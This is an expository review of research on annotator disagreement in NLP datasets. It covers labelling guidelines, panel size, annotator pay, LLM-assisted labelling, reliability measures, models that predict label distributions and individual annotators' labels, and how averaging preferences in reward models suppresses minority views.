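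Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own judgement, which makes the dataset a kind of survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one rule from the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company training software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

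One experiment compared descriptive and prescriptive labelling by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to 60 annotators in the UK, randomly divided into three groups of 20. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members.

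| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Differences in label prevalence do not explain the gap in kappa. The figures imply an expected agreement of 67% to 71% in every group, so the less common label made up roughly a fifth of the answers in each.

The control group judged each post against a one-sentence definition, yet its members agreed no more than the people giving personal opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Annotators given such a short definition may therefore still use their own standards. Röttger and colleagues examined 11 datasets of abusive language and found two that were not clearly descriptive or prescriptive. Disagreement in such datasets is hard to interpret, because annotators may have held different views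 of the comment or guessed differently about the rule they were meant to apply.

The agreement levels are probably lower than they would be for ordinary posts, because the experiment used only posts on which one of three earlier annotators had disagreed with the other two. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether the prescriptive group applied the guidelines correctly.

Aroyo and Welty object to detailed guidelines because they force annotators to make choices they may not consider valid, which removes disagreement without improving quality. For example, the 2002 guidelines for ACE, an information extraction project, required annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital. Annotators following the rule must record her as located in the capital, although one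 clear reading is that she had left. If they all do so, the dataset shows perfect agreement and no sign of the other reading.

This objection is strong when the task is to find out how people understand a sentence, but weaker when the task is to apply a policy. If a website bans slurs even in jokes, an annotator who finds a joke harmless should still mark it, since two users who post the same joke should be treated alike. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the team can fix either. A written rule also lets outsiders see and challenge the standard.

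Guidelines never cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them, according to a 2021 leak that Röttger and colleagues cite, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Annotators may also apply a rule consistently while disagreeing with it, and their labels won't show this. To find such objections, a team could ask a separate group to label the same items by their own judgement, then compare the labels item by item.

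### How many annotators an item needs

Suppose 70% of the people whose views matter would call a comment toxic and 30% would call it harmless. The chance that a random panel of five is unanimous is

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.17

so about one panel in six would show no disagreement at all. Larger panels make this less likely and estimate the 70% more accurately:

| Annotators | Chance that all agree | Standard error of the share |
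|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 26 points |
| 5 | 17% | 20 points |
| 10 | 3% | 14 points |
| 20 | 0.1% | 10 points |
| 100 | almost 0 | 5 points |

Small panels also make comments look less disputed on average. The true entropy of a 70–30 split is 0.88 bits, but panels of five give an average of 0.71. The share of annotator pairs who disagree does not have this bias. For the same split, it averages 0.42 whatever the panel size, so it is a better measure for datasets with few labels per item.

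Aroyo and Welty's finding that the distribution of labels settles at about 15 to 20 annotators per sentence makes these errors easy to underestimate. In the experiment they illustrate, panels of 10, 20 and 30 people labelled 30 sentences. They added up the votes for each relation across all the sentences, and the totals had the same relative distribution with 20 people as with 30, but a different one with 10. Twenty people labelling 30 sentences supply 600 sets of answers, enough to estimate an overall share with a standard error of about two percentage points, but the standard error for a single sentence is about ten points. Aroyo and Welty also say that the number of annotators needed probably depends on the task and that they had not studied this deeply.

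How many labels each item needs depends on what the labels are for. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained an AI model on random subsets of the labels for 3,113 natural language inference items, each of which had 100 labels. Training on about ten labels per item improved the model's predicted label distributions by 87% to 95% as much as training on all 100. The model kept getting better at identifying which items people disagree on until it had 20 to 50 labels per item. Kohli expects these numbers to differ in other tasks.

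### More items or more annotators

Most teams have a budget for a fixed number of labels and must decide how to spread them across items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulates this choice for teams that want to know which of two AI systems better matches human answers. The simulation was fitted to real datasets and tested between 1 and 500 labels per item. The table shows the smallest total number of labels that separated the two systems at p ≤ 0.05, and the number of labels per item that worked best within that total. Accuracy compares the most common labels, while total variation compares the whole response distributions.

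| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3 offensiveness ratings | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise teams to label more items if they want the majority answer, and to recruit more annotators per item, often more than ten, if they want the range of opinion.

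A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per item covers only eight comments, which could not represent a social media platform. Eight are enough in the simulation because it adds the same proportion of noise to the weaker system's answers on every item. The best number of labels per item also depends on the statistical method. For total variation, the confidence intervals were narrowest with five to seven labels on these three datasets. The researchers have not checked the results on newly collected labels.

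The simulation also treats every label as independent, although most annotators label many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real answers. In the toxicity dataset, a single group of annotators had labelled all 20 comments in each batch. When the resampling kept those batches together, the number of labels needed to compare systems by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. One strict annotator affects the results for all 20 comments in a batch, so these labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels would.

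Other evidence favours spreading labels widely. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets of emotion in conversations to test how well a few people's labels predict the rest of the panel's answers. On one dataset, the first additional label for an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a unit of information), and the second by only 0.221. Spreading a fixed labelling budget evenly across items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budget levels tested, significantly at 14 of them. The goal was to cover a whole dataset, so describing any one item may still require many labels.

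A team could work in two rounds, collecting a few labels for every item and then more for the items on which annotators disagreed. With five labels per item in the first round, it would still miss 17% of the items on which opinion is split 70 to 30. The team could estimate how many disputes it had missed by relabelling a random sample of the unanimous items.

### Who is recruited and what they are paid for

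More annotators reduce sampling error only if they come from the population the dataset is meant to represent. *The Consensus Trap* cites an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and most annotation tasks are unusable on a phone. Suppose 80% of these smartphone-only contributors would call a comment toxic, compared with 40% of those with computers. The true share would be 64%, but a platform that reaches only computer users would report about 40%, however many it hired.

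Teams can also lose views they have already collected. The review cites a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities by dropping categories with few people in them. The choice between available groups of annotators can change the labels too. In a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, student annotators consistently saw less aggression than community members did.

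Payment can suppress disagreement among the people who remain. According to the review, annotators often report that giving answers the requester doesn't expect leads to rejected work and penalties on the platform, so some try to guess the answer the requester wants. Suppose a team pays only those who match the majority of a panel of five, and opinion on a comment is split 70 to 30. An annotator with the minority view would be paid about 35% of the time if they answered honestly and 92% of the time if they gave the popular answer. If everyone with the minority view gave the popular answer, the panel would be unanimous and the team would conclude that the comment was clear.

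*The Consensus Trap* uses such findings to make a broader political argument. It describes majority voting as "epistemic violence" and the idea of a single correct label as a failure of governance, and calls for communities to control how their experiences are labelled. Its evidence is narrower, since three researchers grouped the findings of 346 papers into themes without estimating how often fear of rejection changes a label or by how much. The review's search terms included "epistemic justice" and "invisible work", which would tend to favour papers critical of current practice. More than half the papers came from two conferences on human–computer interaction, and only 18 came from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

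The review reports that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised data, but it attributes this to their motivation in one passage and to their lived experience in another. If motivation explains the result, better pay might help, but if experience does, the team would need to recruit different people.

Paying annotators for agreement makes agreement a poor measure, even if one rejects the political argument. Paying them for their time avoids the problem, provided the team has another way to catch careless work, such as control items with obvious answers. Röttger and colleagues paid their annotators at least £16 an hour, about 50% above the London living wage.

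### The labels on offer

Annotators can record only the interpretations that the label set allows. Aroyo and Welty let people choose "none" when a sentence stated no relation between two medical terms, and "other" when it stated a relation that was not on the list. In the 30-sentence experiment, people chose "other" most often, which showed that the list did not suit the sentences.

In another experiment, nine of the 12 votes on one sentence went to "other", two to "associated with" and one to "symptom". Without the "other" option, those nine votes might have produced false agreement on "associated with", or scattered across the list and made a clear sentence look ambiguous.

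Forcing annotators to choose a label can also make indecision look like disagreement. Suppose two annotators find a comment toxic, two find it harmless and six are unsure. If the unsure annotators have to guess, the vote will on average be five to five, the same as for a panel in which five annotators firmly hold each view.

An "unsure" option distinguishes annotators who are uncertain from those who hold a firm view, but it also gives people a quick way to avoid difficult items. Separate options for an unclear comment, missing context and an unclear rule would be more informative, because each problem has a different remedy. However, adding options makes comparisons with older data harder. The maximum entropy is 1 bit with two labels and 1.58 bits with three, so a dataset can appear more disputed simply because annotators had more choices.

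### Labels suggested or produced by language models

Many teams now show annotators a language model's answer and ask them to correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators to test how this changes the labels. In the main task, people read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 themes, such as distrust of vaccines. Some had no help, some saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, with or without being told they came from AI, and some saw the suggested labels already highlighted. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition.

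The researchers counted how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose:

| Annotators required to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators fully agreed most often when suggested labels were already highlighted. The suggestions did not make them faster, though they reported understanding the task better. They failed control questions about as often as annotators without suggestions, so inattention is unlikely to explain the higher agreement.

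The suggestions also changed what the dataset appeared to show. Without them, the majority of annotators labelled four excerpts as showing people basing vaccine decisions on data. With text suggestions, the number rose to 19. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as correct answers, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. A team that tests a model against labels influenced by that model will therefore overestimate the model's performance.

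These results show that suggestions pull people towards the model's answers, but they don't show that the original answers were better. Some annotators may have overlooked a theme and accepted the suggestion because it was right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives an example from a project that labelled characteristics of speakers. Annotators had missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", and a language model caught it.

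*WhoSaidIt* shows annotators model labels only after they have given their own, so the labels can't influence their first answers. A team that keeps both sets of answers can then check for oversights and still study the original disagreement. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may make better suggestions, but better suggestions would give annotators even more reason to accept them.

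Replacing annotators with a model removes disagreement more directly, since one model's answer doesn't show how people differ. Adding a second model may not restore much of that disagreement. In Schroeder and colleagues' main task, Llama 3.1 agreed more with GPT-4's labels (F1 of 0.62) than with the majority labels of unassisted human annotators (F1 of 0.44).

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no consistent or substantial bias towards any demographic group in models' labels. The entropy of the human answers best predicted whether a model would disagree with an annotator, which the study interprets as a sign that models and people find the same items difficult. But part of this relationship is arithmetic, because if annotators split five to five, any single answer will disagree with half of them. A model's labels can therefore be equally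 close to every demographic group's on average and still not show the disagreement within each group.

### What a dataset should publish

Other researchers can study disagreement only if the team releases enough detail. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels of release, each of which makes more of the measures possible:

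| Published information | What others can calculate |
|---|---|
| One merged label per item | Nothing about disagreement |
| Votes for each label | Vote share, entropy, Fleiss' kappa and alpha |
| Each annotator's labels, with a code for each person | CrowdTruth scores, pairwise agreement and groups found from the answers |
| Annotators' characteristics as well | Comparisons between known groups |

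At the second level, a team should publish the number of votes as well as the percentages, because percentages alone don't show how small a panel was.

The study shows that merged labels can hide annotators who rarely agree with the majority beyond chance. In an emotion dataset, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority's labels for "disgust". In a sentiment dataset, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement with the majority. Some of these annotators may have been careless, but someone who receives only the merged labels cannot check.

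A team that releases disaggregated labels should also explain how it collected them. The researchers recommend documenting how the team recruited annotators and assigned items to them. The evidence above suggests also publishing the exact question, the guidelines, the label options, the payment rules and any model suggestions. If the team removed annotators, it should keep their answers in a separate file with the reason for removal, so that others can check whether the removed annotators had disagreed with the others.

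Codes that identify each item's batch also matter, because labels from the same batch may share its peculiarities. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that none of the datasets it assessed included these codes. It also warns that poorly funded groups may be unable to afford many labels per item, which is another reason to make existing datasets easy to reuse.

Publishing more information about annotators makes them easier to identify. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing demographic information "when viable to do so responsibly", but do not say what that requires. In the sentiment dataset they analysed, only one annotator reported a non-binary gender identity and only two were Middle Eastern. Someone who knew that a particular person had taken part could pick out that person's answers, about 40 on average. If the items concerned religion or politics, those answers could expose views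 the person had reason to keep private.

Removing names is not enough to keep annotators anonymous. A team can also give each person a new code in every dataset, so that nobody can link their answers across projects, and restrict demographic details to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. It can merge small groups into broader categories, but this hides the differences the details were meant to reveal. Annotators should know before they start which details the team plans to publish, because the team cannot recall a dataset once others have copied it.

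## Replicating disagreement patterns and using them in AI models

Once a team has published each annotator's labels, other researchers can have new annotators label the same items or train AI models to reproduce the disagreement. Starting with new annotators makes sense because a model can learn the quirks of one panel as easily as views that many people share.

### Comparing two pools of annotators

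In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) extend Cohen's kappa to two pools of annotators who labelled the same items. Every pair of labels in the calculation contains one label from each pool:

κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

Here dₒ is the average disagreement between the pools' labels for the same item, and dₑ is the average disagreement between any label from one pool and any label from the other, regardless of item.

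κₓ can be low even when a replication succeeds. Suppose 80% of a population would call each comment in one half of a dataset toxic, and 20% would say the same of each comment in the other half. Two people then agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so their kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. Two pools from this population would also have a κₓ of about 0.36. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the agreement within each pool:

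normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ₁ × κ₂)

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the kappas of the two pools. In the example this gives 0.36/0.36 = 1.

The normalised figure approximates the correlation between the pools' average answers to each item. With two labels, that average is a vote share, so a value near 1 means that the pools' shares rise and fall together from item to item, even if they aren't equal. If one pool called 30% of comments toxic and the other 50%, but their shares were perfectly correlated, the figure would still be 0.92.

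The researchers applied the method to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Crowdworkers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos on the same platform.

| Emotion | Pools | Kappa within each pool | κₓ | Normalised κₓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
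| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For awe, κₓ is low mainly because annotators within each city rarely agreed. Contentment is more worrying because annotators in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another more than those in the other cities did, yet agreed with those in Mexico City no more than chance would predict. A team working only in Kuala Lumpur would not have discovered this. The data do not show whether the annotators saw the faces differently or understood the word "contentment" differently.

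Two pools that consistently reverse each other's labels, like the two trios in the earlier example, have a κₓ of −1. Wong and colleagues, however, say κₓ cannot in theory fall below 0, and attribute negative values to estimation error. The normalised figure is unstable when a pool's own kappa is close to 0, and the researchers had not yet worked out confidence intervals for it.

The same comparison can test crowdworkers against trusted experts who relabel a random sample. If the crowdworkers agree with each other far more than the experts do, they may have colluded, or the guidelines may have oversimplified the task.

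### Why an average can be stable when people disagree

Many datasets publish the average of several ratings, and the agreement between individual annotators understates how reproducible that average is. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) proposes measuring the agreement between averages instead. A team collects two sets of k ratings per item, averages each set, and calculates an ordinary agreement coefficient between the two sets of averages.

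They tested this on WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs rated for similarity from 1 to 10. Its users rely on the mean of 13 ratings per pair. The researchers collected two new sets of 13 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 between single ratings and 0.940 between the means.

A second round of ratings is not always necessary. If r is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a mean of k ratings:

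rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives 0.946, close to the measured value. The formula also applies to vote shares, which are averages of 0s and 1s. In the example with a kappa of 0.36, vote shares from panels of 20 would have a reliability of 0.92. The pattern of disagreement can therefore be highly reproducible even when an agreement coefficient is far below the usual cutoffs.

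Averages are more stable because individual deviations partly cancel out, whether or not they are mistakes. If half a population rates a pair 2 and the other half rates it 8, the mean rating from large panels will stay near 5, although nobody chose 5. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both kinds of reliability. They know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, but a team can still compare two sets of votes directly.

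### Resampling items and annotators

Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, estimate from a single round of annotation how much response distributions would vary. Their data consist of 6,393 image-label pairs, such as a photograph and the word "muffin". Five annotators said whether each label matched its image, answering "yes", "no" or "don't know".

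An ordinary bootstrap redraws items with their original answers. The researchers also redrew the five answers within each item, because other annotators might have answered differently. A third version smoothed the answers by adding one imaginary vote for each possible answer before redrawing.

| Data | Items where "yes" or "no" led | Items unanimous for "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 6,007 | 3,487 |
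| Answers redrawn | 5,979 | 3,905 |
| Answers redrawn with smoothing | 5,989 | 2,716 |

The number of items with a leading answer barely changes, but the number of unanimous items depends heavily on the method. Without smoothing, an item with five "yes" votes stays unanimous in every redraw, while an item with four out of five becomes unanimous about a third of the time, so the method exaggerates agreement. Smoothing treats five "yes" votes as six out of eight, so a redraw gives five "yes" votes only 24% of the time, which is probably too low for an obvious image.

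Homan and colleagues used these methods to test whether response distributions differed between kinds of image by more than chance would explain. The distributions differed between the 23 labels under all three methods (p < 0.00001). The difference between images that a classifier had matched to the label and images it had not was much less certain, with p-value estimates from 0.00003 to 0.3.

"Muffin" had the most unusual distribution, with many "yes" and "no" votes but few "don't know" votes. The researchers suggest that North Americans think of a sweet cake, while British people think of a flat bread. An annotator who knows only one meaning would not notice any ambiguity. Comparing the answers by country would test this explanation.

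Even redrawing the answers uses only the original pool of annotators, so it would not have revealed that contentment labels differed between Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City.

### Training on the spread of answers

CrowdTruth's unit-annotation score (UAS) is the weighted share of annotators who gave an item a particular label. A team can use this score to weight training examples. The weight multiplies an example's loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce. If "treats" has a UAS of 0.6 for a sentence, the team could train on the sentence as a "treats" example with 60% of the usual weight.

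The model would then learn less from this sentence than from a clear one, but it would still learn that the answer is "yes". To teach it that the answer is disputed, the team could enter the sentence twice, as "yes" with a weight of 0.6 and as "no" with a weight of 0.4, which is equivalent to training on a 60–40 response distribution. If CrowdTruth has nearly eliminated a consistent minority's label, the raw vote shares are a safer source for these weights.

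The usual loss for training on a distribution is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ qₖ

where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and 40% call it harmless. Three models could score as follows:

| Model | Predicted chance of "toxic" | Matches majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
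|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | yes | 0.97 | 0 |
| B | 99% | yes | 2.67 | 0.78 |
| C | 21% | no | 1.49 | 0.78 |

For model A, the cross-entropy is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97, the lowest possible value for this split. For model B, it is −0.6 log₂ 0.99 − 0.4 log₂ 0.01 = 2.67. Both models have the same accuracy against the majority label, although B gives a probability of only 1% to an answer that 40% of people chose. Training on the majority label would favour B, because the cross-entropy against a target of 100% toxic is 0.74 for A and only 0.01 for B.

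Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence so heavily that it ranks model C, which favours the less popular label, above model B. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, so it gives B and C the same score.

When each item has few labels, the target distribution is uncertain. In *Disagreement Matters*, Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues treat the available labels as a small sample of those a whole population could give. Their model, DisCo, learns from annotator-item pairs and predicts the population's distribution of labels.

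### Predicting each annotator's answer

Other models predict how a particular person would label an item. Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. In one, a shared component processes the text and each annotator has a separate output component. In the other, the model represents each annotator as a list of numbers, which it combines with its representation of the text. The second design works better when there are thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. According to the survey, the most successful models allow for differences between annotators but still share information across them.

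In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) compared a standard language model, BERT, with two versions that adjusted its predictions for each annotator. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral themes, such as care and fairness. The simpler version learned three numbers per annotator for each theme, representing that person's leaning towards each possible label, while the larger version learned 771. Average F1 on individual labels was 62.6 for BERT alone, 66.8 for the simpler version and 72.8 for the larger one.

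BERT alone predicts the same answer for every annotator, so it must be wrong about at least one of them whenever they disagree. The improvement shows that annotators have predictable habits, but these habits need not reflect moral perspectives. The simpler version worked about as well when its learned numbers were replaced with statistics on how often each annotator used each label, so differences in strictness may explain much of its gain.

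The larger version did substantially worse than BERT when Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with the merged labels. Many annotators had never labelled tweets on the same topics, so the model had to predict their responses to unfamiliar material. A model can therefore be accurate for annotators who labelled similar items but unreliable when used to simulate a full panel.

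Predicting individuals is harder still when little is known about them. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Reddit users would blame a post's author, using comments those users had written elsewhere on the forum. The best of the methods compared for selecting comments reached 71.4% accuracy. About 70% of all verdicts were "not to blame", so always guessing that verdict would have been nearly as accurate, but it would never have identified anyone who blamed the author.

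### The 2025 shared task

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for models that predict how labels vary between annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the response distribution for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

The organisers replaced cross-entropy, citing research that found it behaves counterintuitively. They used Manhattan distance for distributions over categories. For rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far votes must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They scored individual predictions by error rate, or by average distance as a fraction of the scale. Lower scores are better, and the baseline always predicts the most common distribution or label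 in the training data.

| Dataset | Annotators | Distributions: best | Distributions: baseline | Individuals: best | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr NLI | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

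Models predicted individual annotators' labels best in the two datasets where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers. The leading systems on these datasets used the explanations. If they also had explanations for the test items, the results are less impressive, because an explanation would reveal much of the answer being predicted. The competition used only the first round of VariErr, which includes labels that annotators later withdrew, so models received some credit on that dataset for reproducing mistakes.

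For irony, only one team predicted individuals' labels significantly better than the baseline. Its predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by an average of 21 percentage points (a distance of 0.422 between distributions). Much of this error was probably unavoidable, because most items had only about five labels. If 70% of people would call a reply ironic, even a prediction of exactly 70% would miss the share in a random panel of five by 17 points on average.

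Opt-ICL, the overall winner in both tasks, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made a negligible difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model. The three highest-ranked systems all predicted individual answers, then combined them into distributions.

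Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, the competition did not test whether the systems could predict new annotators' labels.

### Whether language models can anticipate disagreement

A language model that could predict disagreement without any annotator labels would save a lot of money. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They gave models the annotation guidelines and asked them what share of people would choose a given label.

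The study compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained on problems with a single checkable answer. The reasoning models estimated the shares better in 62% of comparisons on random samples, where most annotators agreed, but in only 18% on items chosen because annotators were closely divided. Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons on these divided items. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one answer may leave models poorly suited to questions with several valid answers. The reasoning models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

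In 98% of comparisons on divided items, asking a model directly for a percentage worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. A model that correctly rates "toxic" as slightly more likely may give that answer all ten times.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked instead at disagreement between models. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models, three PhD students and 165 crowdworkers label them using the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts the students disagreed about. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement both among people and between people and models.

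Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in texts and rules is a shared source of disagreement, and suggest sending texts that divide models to human reviewers. This would help a team find unclear rules, but it could miss disputes over values. The three students were the paper's authors, all at Harvard with similar training, so they were unlikely to reveal views that are rare in such a group. If every model gives a comment the majority's label, their agreement will hide the minority of people who disagree. Predicting that a text is hard to classify is also easier than predicting whether people will split 60–40 or 40–60.

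### Scoring distributions and scoring people

Cross-entropy, Manhattan distance and Wasserstein distance compare vote shares, so a model can score well on them without predicting which annotators hold each view. In the earlier example of two trios that always disagree, a model could predict every three-to-three split but swap the two trios' answers. Its Manhattan distance would be 0 even though every individual label was wrong.

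Comparing a model's predictions with each annotator's own labels tests whether it matches the right view to the right person, but an overall average can hide errors about a minority. If two people in a panel of ten always disagree with the other eight, a model that predicts the majority's answer for everyone is right 80% of the time but always wrong about the two dissenters. A team should therefore also report the results for each annotator or group.

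Ni and colleagues also measured whether models predict high variance for the items with high human variance. This measure helps find disputed items, but variance is the same whether 80% or 20% of people say "toxic". A model that swapped the "toxic" and "not toxic" percentages on every item would still get a perfect score.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* sets separate criteria for predicting answers, matching how common each answer is and representing minority views. It also covers whether a model recognises why an item has several possible answers, since ambiguity and differing views can produce the same split. Of the 64 studies it examined, most tested prediction, only one directly tested whether a model recognised the reasons for different answers, and none tested whether models conveyed the range of views in a way useful to readers.

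### Averaged preferences in chatbots

Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns to score answers so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer, A, and 40% prefer a detailed one, B. If the developers train on every vote, the best gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If they train only on the majority's choice, the data look the same as if everyone preferred A, and training keeps widening the gap. The reward model then cannot distinguish a difference in taste from a case where B is plainly dangerous.

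Keeping every vote does not solve the problem, because the next step trains the chatbot to score highly on average. Developers usually also penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the strength of this penalty is β, training ideally multiplies the odds of giving the brief answer (A) by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1 and a chatbot that initially gave both answers equally often, the odds become about 58 to 1, so it would give the brief answer about 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer the detailed one.

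Averaging can also change safety labels. About 70% of Black annotators and 36% of White annotators called the "lynching tree" conversation in DICES unsafe. A panel with five White annotators for every Black annotator would average 42% "unsafe" votes, so a safety model trained on the majority label would usually learn that the reply was acceptable.

### When a system needs one decision

A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, however carefully its developers have recorded people's views. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that many applications need a single label and that their model is poorly suited to providing one. A chatbot can instead summarise several views or adapt to the user, but someone must still decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

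Supporters of keeping the distribution can reply that it allows better decisions than a majority label. Suppose leaving a comment up costs h for each person who finds it toxic, and removing it costs c for each person who finds it harmless. If p is the share who find it toxic, removal does less harm when

p > c / (c + h)

If h is twice c, the website should remove any comment that more than a third of people find toxic. It would remove a comment that 40% of people find toxic, even though the majority called it harmless. But somebody has to choose h and c, and decide whether everyone's reaction should count equally.

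Discarding disputed items can change the mix of answers a model is trained on. In Homan and colleagues' image data, "yes" was the leading answer for 60% of the items on which "yes" or "no" led, but for 71% of the unanimous items.

*Jury Learning* lets developers choose the make-up of a simulated panel and predicts how its members would vote. This makes it visible whose views count, but the developer still decides. For a rule against harassment, there is a case for giving more seats to the people harassers target, because they may recognise threats that others miss. Someone who thinks the rule should reflect all users' standards could reasonably object, even if both sides agreed that the labels accurately record what people think.
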